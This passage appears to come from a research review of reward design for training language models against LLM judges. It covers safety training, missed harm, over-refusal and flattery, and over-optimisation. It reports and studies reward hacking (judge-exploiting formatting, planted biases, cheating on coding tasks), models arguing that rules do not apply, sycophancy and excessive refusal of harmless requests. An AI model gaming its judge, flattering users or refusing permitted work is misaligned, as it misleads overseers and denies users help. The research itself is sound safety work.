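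The pilot provides little evidence about chat, because its judge was asked about authorship instead of quality and its tasks had answers that a program could check. In the main runs with the same seed, the yes-probability also averaged about 40% at the start, so most responses were in a region where $\log p$ and the margin space responses similarly. A chat judge that approves nearly everything gives yes-probabilities near 100%, where the two differ most. The pilot also used the same $\beta$ of 0.003 for every form, although the balance between reward and penalty depends on the form once training has moved the model away from its starting point.

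The main experiments compared rewards from different sources, with three runs each. One reward was the judge's $\log p$ for having written the answer, and another was the same judge's $\log p$ for the answer being correct. The third was a bare verdict from a program that knew the right answer. The table gives the average final accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Starting model | $\log p$, authorship | $\log p$, correctness | Program's bare verdict |
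|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 57.9 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 69.0 |
| Maths | 55.7 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Programming | 38.8 | 44.3 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| Database queries | 47.9 | 59.8 | 40.6 | 59.0 |

The 40.6 is an average of three runs, including one that scored zero after the policy drifted into a format the accuracy test rejected. The other two reached 60.3 and 61.5. Excluding the failed run, a fallible judge with graded scores trained the policy about as well as a reliable program with a bare verdict. Ties are a likely reason. The program gave all four responses the same reward in 74% to 93% of groups, while the authorship score rarely did.

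The judge was much better at these tasks than the policy, so a wrong answer was evidence that the judge had not written the text. This may explain why a question about authorship improves accuracy. To test this, the researchers took 100 correct answers per subject and made each one wrong with the smallest edit they could, such as changing the final number. This lowered $\log p$ by an average of 1.2 to 4.3, depending on the subject, while adding a harmless heading changed it by only 0.6 to 0.8. The edits to the maths and commonsense answers left the explanation contradicting the final answer, so the judge may have reacted partly to the contradiction.

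The reward still diverged from accuracy in places. On database queries, the judge's average yes-probability for wrong answers rose from 0.36–0.40 on the first pass through the training questions to 0.47–0.49 on the second, while the average for correct answers stayed near 0.95.

### Ratings, soft verdicts and ranks

Other experiments test the broader idea that a reward should carry more information than a yes or no. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two small policies with GRPO on medical and science questions. For each criterion in a rubric, the judge wrote a critique of the response, then gave either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the finished policies.

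Ratings produced the higher average score in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they did so in seven of eight, though most gains were small and the largest was from 0.557 to 0.589. With a weaker 3-billion-parameter judge, they did so in only three of eight. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs of responses in every setting.

With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings agreed with the majority view of three stronger models less often than true-or-false verdicts did, in all four settings. The policies improved anyway, which suggests that telling more responses apart can be worth some loss of accuracy. This supports graded rewards in general, but a rating measures how fully a response meets a criterion, while a margin measures how sure the judge is that the response meets it. A response that clearly does half of what the user asked could get a rating of 5 out of 10 and a strongly negative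 margin.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, compared $p$ with the bare verdict more closely. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with three relatives of GRPO, using two judges. Each judge saw a reference answer and the last line of the policy's response, and decided whether the two matched. On maths, the scores from the two forms of reward never differed by more than 0.8 points. The match was probably so easy to judge that nearly every probability was close to 0 or 1, which makes $p$ almost identical to a bare verdict.

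On college-level questions from many subjects, where answers vary more in wording, the results depended on the algorithm. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Algorithm | 72B judge: bare verdict | 72B judge: $p$ | 7B judge: bare verdict | 7B judge: $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 26.6 | 30.3 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 30.3 | 28.8 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| REINFORCE Leave-One-Out | 28.4 | 30.6 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

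The probability did better in four of the six comparisons. The most relevant results are for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, the tested method closest to GRPO, where the gain was about 2 points with both judges. Su and colleagues did not test the logarithm or the margin. Judging is also much easier with a reference answer than in open-ended chat.

A final option makes the choice between $s$, $\log p$ and $p$ irrelevant. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace GRPO's standardised rewards with ranks. The best response in a group gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are spaced evenly between them:

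$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\text{rank}_i - 1)}{G-1}.$$

With rank-based advantages, four responses get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. Since $p$ and $\log p$ always rise with the margin $s$, all three give the same ranking and therefore the same update, apart from ties created by rounding. Ranking also removes any distortion of the judge's scores that preserves their order within a group, while ordinary GRPO on the margin removes fewer kinds of distortion. The bare verdict still leaves ties, which the software would have to break.

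Choi and colleagues argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so their rankings are more reliable than the sizes of their scores. Using conventional reward models, they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on a rank-based version of GRPO. GPT-5 then compared the answers with those of GRPO-trained models after the same number of steps. For the 8B model, the rank-based version won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat. It reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

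Some of this speed may come from larger updates. With eight responses per group, the average squared advantage is 1.71 with ranks and 1 with GRPO. The larger advantages also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, and the paper reports that the rank-based policies moved away from the starting model faster. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would show how much of the gain comes from the ranking itself.

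Ranks also discard information in a good judge's margins. If three responses have margins of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 and a fourth has −8, ranking preserves differences among the first three that the outlier would otherwise shrink. But it gives the response at 4.9 an advantage of −0.67, although its margin is almost as high as the best. If all four margins in a group lie within 0.06 of each other, ranking still produces advantages from −2 to 2, so noise affects the policy even more than it does under standard GRPO.

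## Does this training make chat models safer or more helpful?

Training against a judge can make a chat model much safer, but it often makes the model less helpful. In the most detailed study, Llama 3.1 8B carried out 29% of harmful requests before training and between 2% and 17% afterward, depending on the reward and the run. With most of these rewards, its answers to ordinary questions got worse.

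None of the main studies of chat behaviour used the yes-minus-no margin as the reward. Two relied mainly on yes-probabilities, one used only the judge's verdict, and one used a rating from 1 to 5. The two yes-probability studies are the closest guide to how training on the margin would affect chat behaviour.

### Safety training with a yes-probability

Lee, Moon and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct using rewards from the commercial judge Jev. The reward decreased as the probability of harm rose on harmful prompts, and as the probability of a refusal rose on all others.

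Each training step used 32 prompts, 40% of them harmful requests. The rest were half general instructions and half borderline requests, many of which sound dangerous but are harmless.

The researchers then changed one part of the reward at a time:

- Bare verdict: on harmful prompts, Jev's bare verdict replaced its probability.
- Delegation: when Jev was less than 93% confident about a response to a harmful prompt, GPT-4o mini gave a yes-or-no verdict instead.
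- Text verdict: GPT-4o mini gave a yes-or-no verdict on every response to a harmful prompt.
- Helpfulness term: on the other prompts, Jev also rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. The reward was the expected rating divided by 4, minus the probability of a refusal.
- WildGuard: this open safety classifier replaced Jev as the source of the yes-probability.

The table shows results in per cent after 300 training steps, with two runs for each reward. The 300 harmful requests come from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and the 1,319 borderline requests come from OR-Bench-Hard, a test of excessive refusal. For the win rate, GPT-OSS-120B compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval's 805 general instructions.

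| Policy and reward | Harmful requests carried out | Borderline requests refused | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: starting model | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Llama: yes-probability | 4.0 / 15.3 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 22.7 / 34.1 |
| Llama: bare verdict | 16.3 / 16.7 | 9.0 / 24.0 | 27.5 / 33.9 |
| Llama: delegation | 2.3 / 9.7 | 49.7 / 39.3 | 17.0 / 26.2 |
| Llama: text verdict | 6.0 / 7.7 | 29.7 / 31.5 | 25.3 / 33.1 |
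| Llama: helpfulness term | 1.7 / 3.3 | 42.8 / 22.9 | 59.4 / 53.2 |
| Llama: WildGuard | 4.0 / 6.3 | 59.1 / 19.6 | 40.3 / 45.2 |
| Qwen: starting model | 24.0 | 17.9 | 50 |
| Qwen: yes-probability | 5.3 / 4.7 | 47.8 / 76.9 | 16.8 / 19.7 |
| Qwen: delegation | 6.0 / 23.7 | 74.3 / 17.7 | 13.3 / 20.0 |
| Qwen: text verdict | 17.0 / 19.7 | 19.2 / 15.5 | 17.8 / 25.6 |
| Qwen: helpfulness term | 2.7 / 11.7 | 70.2 / 26.6 | 44.1 / 46.5 |

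Training on the yes-probability made both models safer in both runs, but the size of the gain depended on when training stopped. In one Llama run, the model carried out 4 of the 300 harmful requests after 200 steps, but 46 after 300 steps. In a run with the text verdict, the share carried out fell from 73% after 100 steps to under 2% after 200. Because the results changed this much during training and each reward had only two runs, small differences between rows are weak evidence of a real difference.

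Helpfulness fell much more consistently. The researchers tested 15 checkpoints of Llama trained on the yes-probability, including runs with other learning rates and KL penalties, and all 15 lost to the starting model on helpfulness. This is probably because the reward on ordinary prompts only penalised refusals, so a short, poor answer could score as well as a good one. Llama's average answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other.

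Adding the helpfulness term fixed this for Llama, which then beat its starting model in both runs. Its answers, at just over 300 tokens, were still shorter than the starting model's, so a judge's preference for long answers cannot explain the wins. Qwen improved but still lost to its starting model. The researchers did not check GPT-OSS-120B's comparisons against human preferences.

The models still refused too often, especially Qwen. When the reward was the yes-probability, Qwen's refusals of borderline requests rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in another, even though the reward penalised refusals on such prompts. For every reward tested on Qwen, the trained model that carried out fewer harmful requests also refused more borderline ones. Some of the safety gain therefore probably came from general caution rather than better judgement about which requests are dangerous.

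Delegation to a second judge also increased Llama's refusals. In a later check against human labels, GPT-4o mini mislabeled 58% of the harmless responses in Jev's uncertain range as harmful. Under delegation, the mislabeled responses would have received a reward of zero. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, mislabeled 26% of the same harmless responses.

### Harm that the judge misses

A policy can improve on safety tests while still producing the kinds of harm its judge fails to detect. To check for this, Lee, Moon and colleagues had two other models, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-120B, label the training responses, but never used these labels in the reward.

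The researchers counted a response as a confident miss if one of these models called it harmful and Jev called it safe with at least 93% confidence. They tracked two measures. The share is the number of confident misses divided by the number of harmful responses. The amount is the number of confident misses divided by the number of all responses to harmful prompts. The two are related by

$$\text{amount} = \text{share} \times \text{proportion of responses that are harmful}.$$

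The share can therefore rise while the amount falls, if harmful responses become rare enough. The table gives counts per 1,000 responses to harmful prompts, using Qwen3Guard's labels and one Llama run for each reward:

| Reward | Steps | Harmful responses | Confident misses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-probability | First 50 | 103 | 14.8 | 14% |
| Yes-probability | 150 to 299 | 30 | 5.4 | 18% |
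| Bare verdict | First 50 | 171 | 24.1 | 14% |
| Bare verdict | 150 to 299 | 165 | 39.3 | 24% |

With the yes-probability, confident misses fell by 64% and other harmful responses by 72%, so confident misses made up a larger share of the remaining harmful responses. Confident misses fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability, including those with the helpfulness term, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. With the bare verdict, they rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The safety benchmark alone would not have shown this rise, because the models from both runs carried out fewer harmful requests than the starting model.

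GRPO's arithmetic suggests why the two rewards differ. Suppose a harmful prompt gets four refusals with a harm probability of 0.1%, two harmful answers that the judge misses, at 5%, and two that it recognises, at 95%. The advantages below include those for the margin, here the log-odds that the response is harmless:

| Response | Bare verdict | Yes-probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
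| Harmful answer the judge misses | 0.58 | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| Harmful answer the judge recognises | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.59 |

Training on this group with either of the experiment's rewards makes the missed harm more likely, because it scores much higher than the recognised harm. Later in training, a typical group might have seven refusals and one harmful answer that the judge misses. Under the bare verdict, all eight tie and the policy learns nothing from them. Under the yes-probability, the harmful answer scores 0.95 and the refusals score 0.999, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this small gap into an advantage of −2.65 for the harmful answer.

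Missed harm would therefore fall only late in training if the reward were the yes-probability, and nothing would reduce it if the reward were the bare verdict. The researchers did not test this explanation or train with the margin. In this example, the margin would discourage missed harm in both groups, but no form of the reward would help if the judge gave a harmful answer the same probability as a refusal.

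The evidence that the bare verdict caused the increase is also incomplete. On Llama, the amount also rose with the text verdict and with delegation, but not significantly. On Qwen, it fell slightly with both, and the researchers did not try Jev's bare verdict on that model. The significant increase with the bare verdict on Llama was limited to medical and mental-health prompts, where the amount rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points. GPT-OSS-120B's labels showed no significant change on those prompts.

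Using a yes-probability as the reward does not always prevent the problem either. When WildGuard supplied the reward, the share of responses that Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe barely changed. The share that GPT-OSS-120B labeled unsafe rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, a significant increase, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a developer who relied on it alone would have missed the change.

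### Checking the judge before and during training

Lee, Moon and colleagues turned these checks into a four-stage protocol for deciding whether a judge is fit to supply the reward:

1. Before training, fix the judge's question and choose a confidence threshold. The rule takes the lowest threshold at which the judge's confident answers are at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled examples. For Jev, this gave the 93% threshold.
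2. Score a larger set of responses with human labels to see which way the judge errs. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses but never confidently flagged a harmless one.
3. Train a policy and compare the amount of confidently passed harm early and late in the run. A significant fall passes, and a significant rise means the developer should change the judge or the form of reward. Any other result goes to the fourth stage, as does a significant rise by a second model's labels.
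4. Have people label responses from the end of training.

The second stage also tests whether another judge would catch Jev's mistakes. Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had missed. If the two judges' errors were independent, it would have missed only about three. Raising the confidence threshold to 99% cut Jev's confident misses from 11.2% of harmful responses to 1.9%, but a second judge would have needed to check 63% of all responses.

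A commercial judge can change whenever its provider releases a new version, so the protocol includes rules for repeating the checks. When Jev was updated during the study, rescoring all 4,324 test responses cost 14 cents. The two versions gave the same verdict on at least 98% of the responses in every dataset, and confident misses fell from 30 to 29. The researchers fixed only the threshold rule in advance and based the other criteria on this study's results, so the protocol still needs to be tested on a judge that was not used to develop it.

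For the fourth stage, two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used the yes-probability with a stronger KL penalty. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for 13% of these (95% confidence interval 5% to 23%). Qwen3Guard had called 18 of the 60 "unsafe", the label used for the amount and the share, and the final human label was "harmful" for 11% of those 18. Qwen3Guard's labels therefore overstated the number of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine.

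The human labels were uncertain too. The two annotators' agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they never both called a confidently passed response harmful. Ten such responses were harmful according to the final labels. GPT-4o mini flagged none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged only one, which was the same response. People may also find it hard to agree on much of the harm that the judges miss.

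Qwen3Guard's labels could still show the right trends even if its counts are too high, because it labelled early and late responses the same way. However, the audit covered only late responses, and none from the bare-verdict runs. No human labels confirm that missed harm rose in those runs.

### Training towards written rules

A developer can ask the judge whether a response follows a written rule, instead of asking a general question about harm. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-CTRL*, using rules that the chat model itself had generated. They first asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct how it handles a category of requests, such as those involving discrimination. They then sampled eight responses to a request in that category and rewarded those that followed the model's stated rule.

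The judge was a frozen copy of the same model. It assessed each response under eight system prompts, four based on moral theories such as utilitarianism and four that each rejected one of those theories. The software averaged the eight yes-probabilities. A vague rule such as "be safe" can mean different things to different judges, so the researchers expected the mix of prompts to make such rules harder to satisfy.

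A model could score perfectly by stating that it refuses everything and then doing so. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues added a second yes-probability, weighted at 0.4, for whether the response engaged with the request or refused only because the rule required it. They also mixed ordinary instruction-following examples into the training.

After at most about 380 updates, the model's failure rate on HarmBench fell from 15% to 0.5%, and its accuracy on a general-knowledge test stayed within about two percentage points of the original. But refusals of harmless messages from real users rose from 1% to 10%, which would be a serious drawback in an everyday assistant. In one example, a user asked for sharp comebacks for a bullied character in a story. The trained model refused to write them and offered gentler alternatives, and all eight versions of the judge approved the response.

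These figures are not comparable with those for Jev. Lee, Moon and colleagues measured a 28.7% failure rate on HarmBench for the same starting model, almost twice as high, so the two studies must have run the test differently.

It is also unclear how much the written rules helped. For comparison, Pres and colleagues trained a model with a judge that was given no rule and only decided whether it would endorse the response as its own. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write new requests that each model should refuse under its stated rules. The original model refused 36% of these and the model trained on its rules refused 62%, but the model trained without rules refused slightly more than that.

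The same reward can also train the rules to fit the behaviour. In one case, the original model had a rule against discriminatory content but agreed to look for signs that minority applicants might not fit a university's "traditional values". After this training, its rule covered only extreme cases, such as instructions for making explosives. The model still agreed to assess the applicants, but its consistency score rose from 0 to 1. A model can get full marks for following a weak rule, so a developer who wants safer behaviour has to keep the rule fixed or write it themselves.

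Results were weaker for Qwen3 8B, which complied with almost everything before training. The eight versions of the judge nearly always agreed, so the scores carried little information about which messages the model should refuse. Training Qwen3 8B on its responses made it safer but also less willing to answer harmless messages. All the results come from single runs, with a judge no larger than the policy.

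### When later training rewards breaking the rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used a much stronger judge and tested whether the effects of training with it would last. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on a constitution with five rules. Three required the model to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were preferences for certain cheeses and for America. The original model lacked these preferences, so any effect of the training would be easy to see.

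The model trained first on synthetic documents describing the rules, then on example answers that followed them, and finally with 60 steps of GRPO. During GRPO, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each answer with the constitution, and the reward was only a verdict on whether the answer was helpful and broke no rule.

Afterwards, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. It also gave harmful answers to at most 1.4% of dangerous requests disguised as maths problems, compared with 8.1% for the original model. However, the example answers had already lowered this rate before GRPO began, so the drop can't be attributed to the judge's reward.

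Some results got worse during the GRPO stage. The model's rate of lying under pressure had fallen in the earlier stages but returned almost to its original level, even though the judge checked for honesty. The researchers trained three versions of the model, which differed in the reasons the constitution gave for its rules. In simulated office tasks, two versions took harmful actions more often than the original model, in 9.6% and 6.5% of cases compared with 2.4%.

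Khursheed and colleagues then trained the models with rewards that contradicted the constitution. In one experiment, a judge rated how fully each response met the user's request, and GRPO rewarded harmful answers to requests disguised as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers to these requests had risen from 8% to 82%, while the models trained on the constitution had reached 60%. By 120 steps, the rates were roughly equal.

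Continuing to reward the constitution on the other prompts slowed this down, but the rate still reached 65% after 120 steps. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm resisted about as well as the others, so the delay seems to come from constitution training in general rather than from that rule.

Before 92% of the trained models' harmful answers, their written reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". For the original model, the figure was 34%. A developer who reads the reasoning could use such arguments as a warning sign.

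A second experiment trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on impossible versions of programming problems rose from 3% to 38%. The constitution-trained models also learned to cheat, even when about a quarter of each training step consisted of questions scored by the constitution judge. Those questions were single-turn conversations, and what the models learned from them about not gaming a metric did not carry over to the coding tasks. However, on short writing tasks unlike those in training, the constitution-trained models cheated only about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

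The test was deliberately harsh, since half the prompts in the first experiment carried the disguise and every coding task in the second allowed cheating. The results also come from a single 20-billion-parameter model, trained once on each version of the constitution. Even so, a developer who trains a model for safety and later trains it for something else should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

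### How the judge's instructions can encourage flattery

A judge with reasonable-sounding instructions can also make a model worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes 41 GRPO runs on Llama 3.2 3B that used a judge's rating as the reward and differed only in the judge's rubric. For each of 20 values, such as empathy or supportiveness, one rubric favoured the value and another favoured its opposite. The remaining run used a neutral rubric.

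The researchers had Claude Opus write the rubrics without mentioning flattery, but some of the rubrics still rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric favoured responses that validated the user's views, and under the social harmony rubric, the judge was to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

A separate model then assessed each policy's answers to more than 3,000 messages designed to invite agreement. It counted an answer as inappropriate agreement if the answer endorsed, or did not challenge, a claim that needed correction. Its assessments matched the majority view of three human labellers on 92% of a test set.

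After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% for the rubrics that favoured a value, 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% for the neutral rubric. The rate was higher with the favouring rubric than with its opposite for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 percentage points. The average gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, with no sign of levelling off.

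The researchers found these values by searching about 3,600 for ones likely to cause the problem, so they were not a fair sample. In the last round of tests, a judge told to prioritise a value chose between a flattering response and an appropriate one in 20 scenarios. The researchers kept values for which the judge picked the flattering response at least 85% of the time. When they repeated the training with 20 randomly chosen values, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

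A three-point difference after training is small, given how strongly the judge favoured flattery in those tests. One possible reason is that the test pairs were built to differ in flattery, while the eight responses sampled for an ordinary prompt may all agree with the user about equally. GRPO would then have little to reinforce.

Other factors can increase flattery as much or more. The same researchers found that human raters in three public datasets also favoured more agreeable responses, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, although often when agreement was justified. Across 14 existing models, placing a short profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points without further training.

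## What happens when the model is optimised too far against the judge?

When a chat model is over-optimised against the judge, the judge's score keeps rising, but the model's answers stop improving and often get worse. Developers can't detect this from the judge's score alone, so they need an independent check, such as human labels or a test that isn't used in the reward. In experiments, models have received nearly perfect scores for wrong answers, and even for refusing harmless requests.

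Most of these experiments used a rating, a yes-probability or a verdict alone as the reward. The reward most similar to the yes-minus-no margin came from a study of maths problems, which applied a logistic function to the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits.

### The warning sign

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the typical pattern for conventional reward models. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised a chat model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the chat model's scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while its score from the larger one rose and then fell.

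They expressed the larger model's score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each setup. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The whole gain is gone at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. When the researchers instead sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest score, the curve was $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which returns to zero at twice the peak distance. The constants differ between setups, so a developer can't use these formulas to work out in advance when a new judge's score will stop being reliable.

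A run can also fail without any early improvement in quality. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small models on grade-school maths with judges that did not see the correct answers. The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but average accuracy on separate problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points for any pairing of policy and judge. Wang does not count this as over-optimisation in Gao's sense, because quality did not rise first. In both cases, the warning sign for a developer is a judge score that rises while a separate measure of quality stays flat or falls.

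The check can also mislead if it uses the training samples. The accuracy of answers sampled during training rose in 11 of Wang's 12 pairings. To find out why, Wang tested two of the policies on separate problems after 50 steps. With tokens sampled at random, as in training, accuracy was 13 and 23 points higher than before training. With the most likely token always chosen, accuracy had changed by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, which could be chance. The policies had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers they already favoured. Training on the correct answers had the same early effect, so this is not a sign of exploitation, but it can hide a lack of real progress.

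### Where the errors come from

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

Over-optimisation occurs when training raises the bias term while quality stalls or falls.

Some judge biases are present from the start and affect ordinary answers. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) gives an example from the one GRPO run out of 16 that went wrong. The policy was Qwen3 4B. GPT-4o could see the reference answer, and the reward was its written verdict on whether the policy's answer matched. Around step 400, judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions suddenly jumped. At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The policy had switched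 to longer, heavily formatted answers.

Su then asked GPT-4o to add similar formatting to the other models' answers without changing their content. The same judge marked 17.3% of the untrained model's reformatted answers as correct, up from 5.3%. Scores for the models that had not learned the trick rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. GPT-4o may have added some correct facts while reformatting, so part of the increase could be genuine. Five repeat gradings of the suspicious answers all gave between 32% and 34%, so random error is not the explanation.

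Other errors appear only when the policy writes text unlike anything the judge scores reliably. A test on ordinary answers cannot measure these errors, because the policy hasn't written the relevant answers yet. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used frozen copies of three judges to measure how often each accepted wrong answers before and after a policy had trained against it. The 8-billion-parameter judge's rate rose from 44% to 93%. This judge was initially the strictest of the three but ended up accepting the most wrong answers.

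The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate quality. Suppose quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, the best-scoring of 16 responses will then score about 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its true quality will be only about 1.25 above. In this simple model, choosing from more responses still improves quality, but the score exaggerates the gain. GRPO is less exposed to this kind of noise because random errors average out over many updates, unlike errors tied to particular wording. Noise matters more when a developer saves 20 checkpoints and deploys the one with the highest judge score.

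Selection alone can produce a large gap between score and quality. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judge them. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate exceeded the share that passed the tests by 20 percentage points. When the judge selected from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, but the share that passed only rose from 27% to 29%. The model wasn't trained against the judge, so these errors were already present in its ordinary output.

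### What the margin adds

The margin gives a confident mistake a much larger reward than an uncertain one. Suppose seven sound answers have margins of 1, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 and 5, and an eighth, worthless answer wrongly gets a margin of 14. The table shows some of the resulting advantages for the margin $s$, the logarithm of the yes-probability, and the yes-probability $p$:

| Answer | Margin | Advantage from $s$ | Advantage from $\log p$ | Advantage from $p$ |
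|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless answer | 14 | 2.52 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Best sound answer | 5 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Second-best sound answer | 4 | −0.10 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Weakest sound answer | 1 | −0.88 | −2.42 | −2.37 |

All three rewards favour the worthless answer, but $p$ and $\log p$ reinforce the sound answers almost as strongly and mainly discourage the weakest one. With the margin, the worthless answer gets 15 times the advantage of the best sound answer, and the second-best becomes less likely.

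The margin also has no upper limit, so even when most responses contain the trick, the policy can still raise its reward with versions that push the judge's probability of "yes" closer to 1.

This argument rests on the formula, not on an experiment. The pilot in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* used the margin as a reward, but it compared accuracy gains after a short run and did not measure over-optimisation. Capping the reward does not prevent over-optimisation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the reward was capped at 9, and most policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached the cap while their scores from another judge collapsed. If the formula is a good guide, the margin makes exploitation faster or more extreme, but other rewards can be exploited too.

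### How soon a policy finds a weakness

GRPO can only reinforce what the policy writes, so a bias in the judge has no effect until a response triggers it. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted biases in a judge to study when they take effect. The policy was Qwen3 4B, and Qwen3.5 27B scored its responses against a rubric. A second copy of Qwen3.5 27B added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a particular feature. The researchers recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the policy began to gain the bonus at the expense of the rubric score.

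The experiments tested four features on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. The table gives the step at which this began and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful response had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did.

| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
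|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Tone | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

Features that were more common in bad responses took longest to spread. This may be because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. A feature that often appears in good answers gains probability along with them, but for one that mostly appears in bad answers, the bonus has to be large enough to make up for the low rubric score. The pattern is only suggestive because there were just six runs, but it also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

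The researchers suspect that the two runs showed no exploitation because the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time. Longer training might have changed the result, so a few hundred steps without exploitation do not show that a judge is safe to use for longer.

Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the format feature, which was also the hardest to produce. When asked for it, the untrained model succeeded in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

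The damage was visible on a separate health benchmark. Training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the model trained on instructions with the same bonus scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. The researchers suggest that this judge may also rate answers with the learned habits more highly. Natural biases may be weaker than a bonus of 0.5, and several may act at once.

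### Whether a better judge prevents it

A more accurate judge limits the damage but does not reliably prevent it. The most systematic test is Wang's study of maths problems, in which Wang paired two policies, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and ran each pairing two to four times. The reward was $\sigma(as+b)$, where $s$ is the margin, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that Wang fitted for each judge before training. There was no KL penalty.

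The table covers the smaller policy, which solved 33% of separate problems before training. The second column gives the probability that the judge initially scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The last column measures how much the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose late in training, where 0% means no rise and 100% means the judge accepted every wrong answer.

| Judge | Ranks a random pair correctly | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Problems solved at step 150 | Rise in acceptance of wrong answers |
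|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 9% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 2% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% | 60% → 91% | 11% | 83% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83% | 59% → 94% | 21% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 60% → 88% | 30% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 25% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% | 37% |

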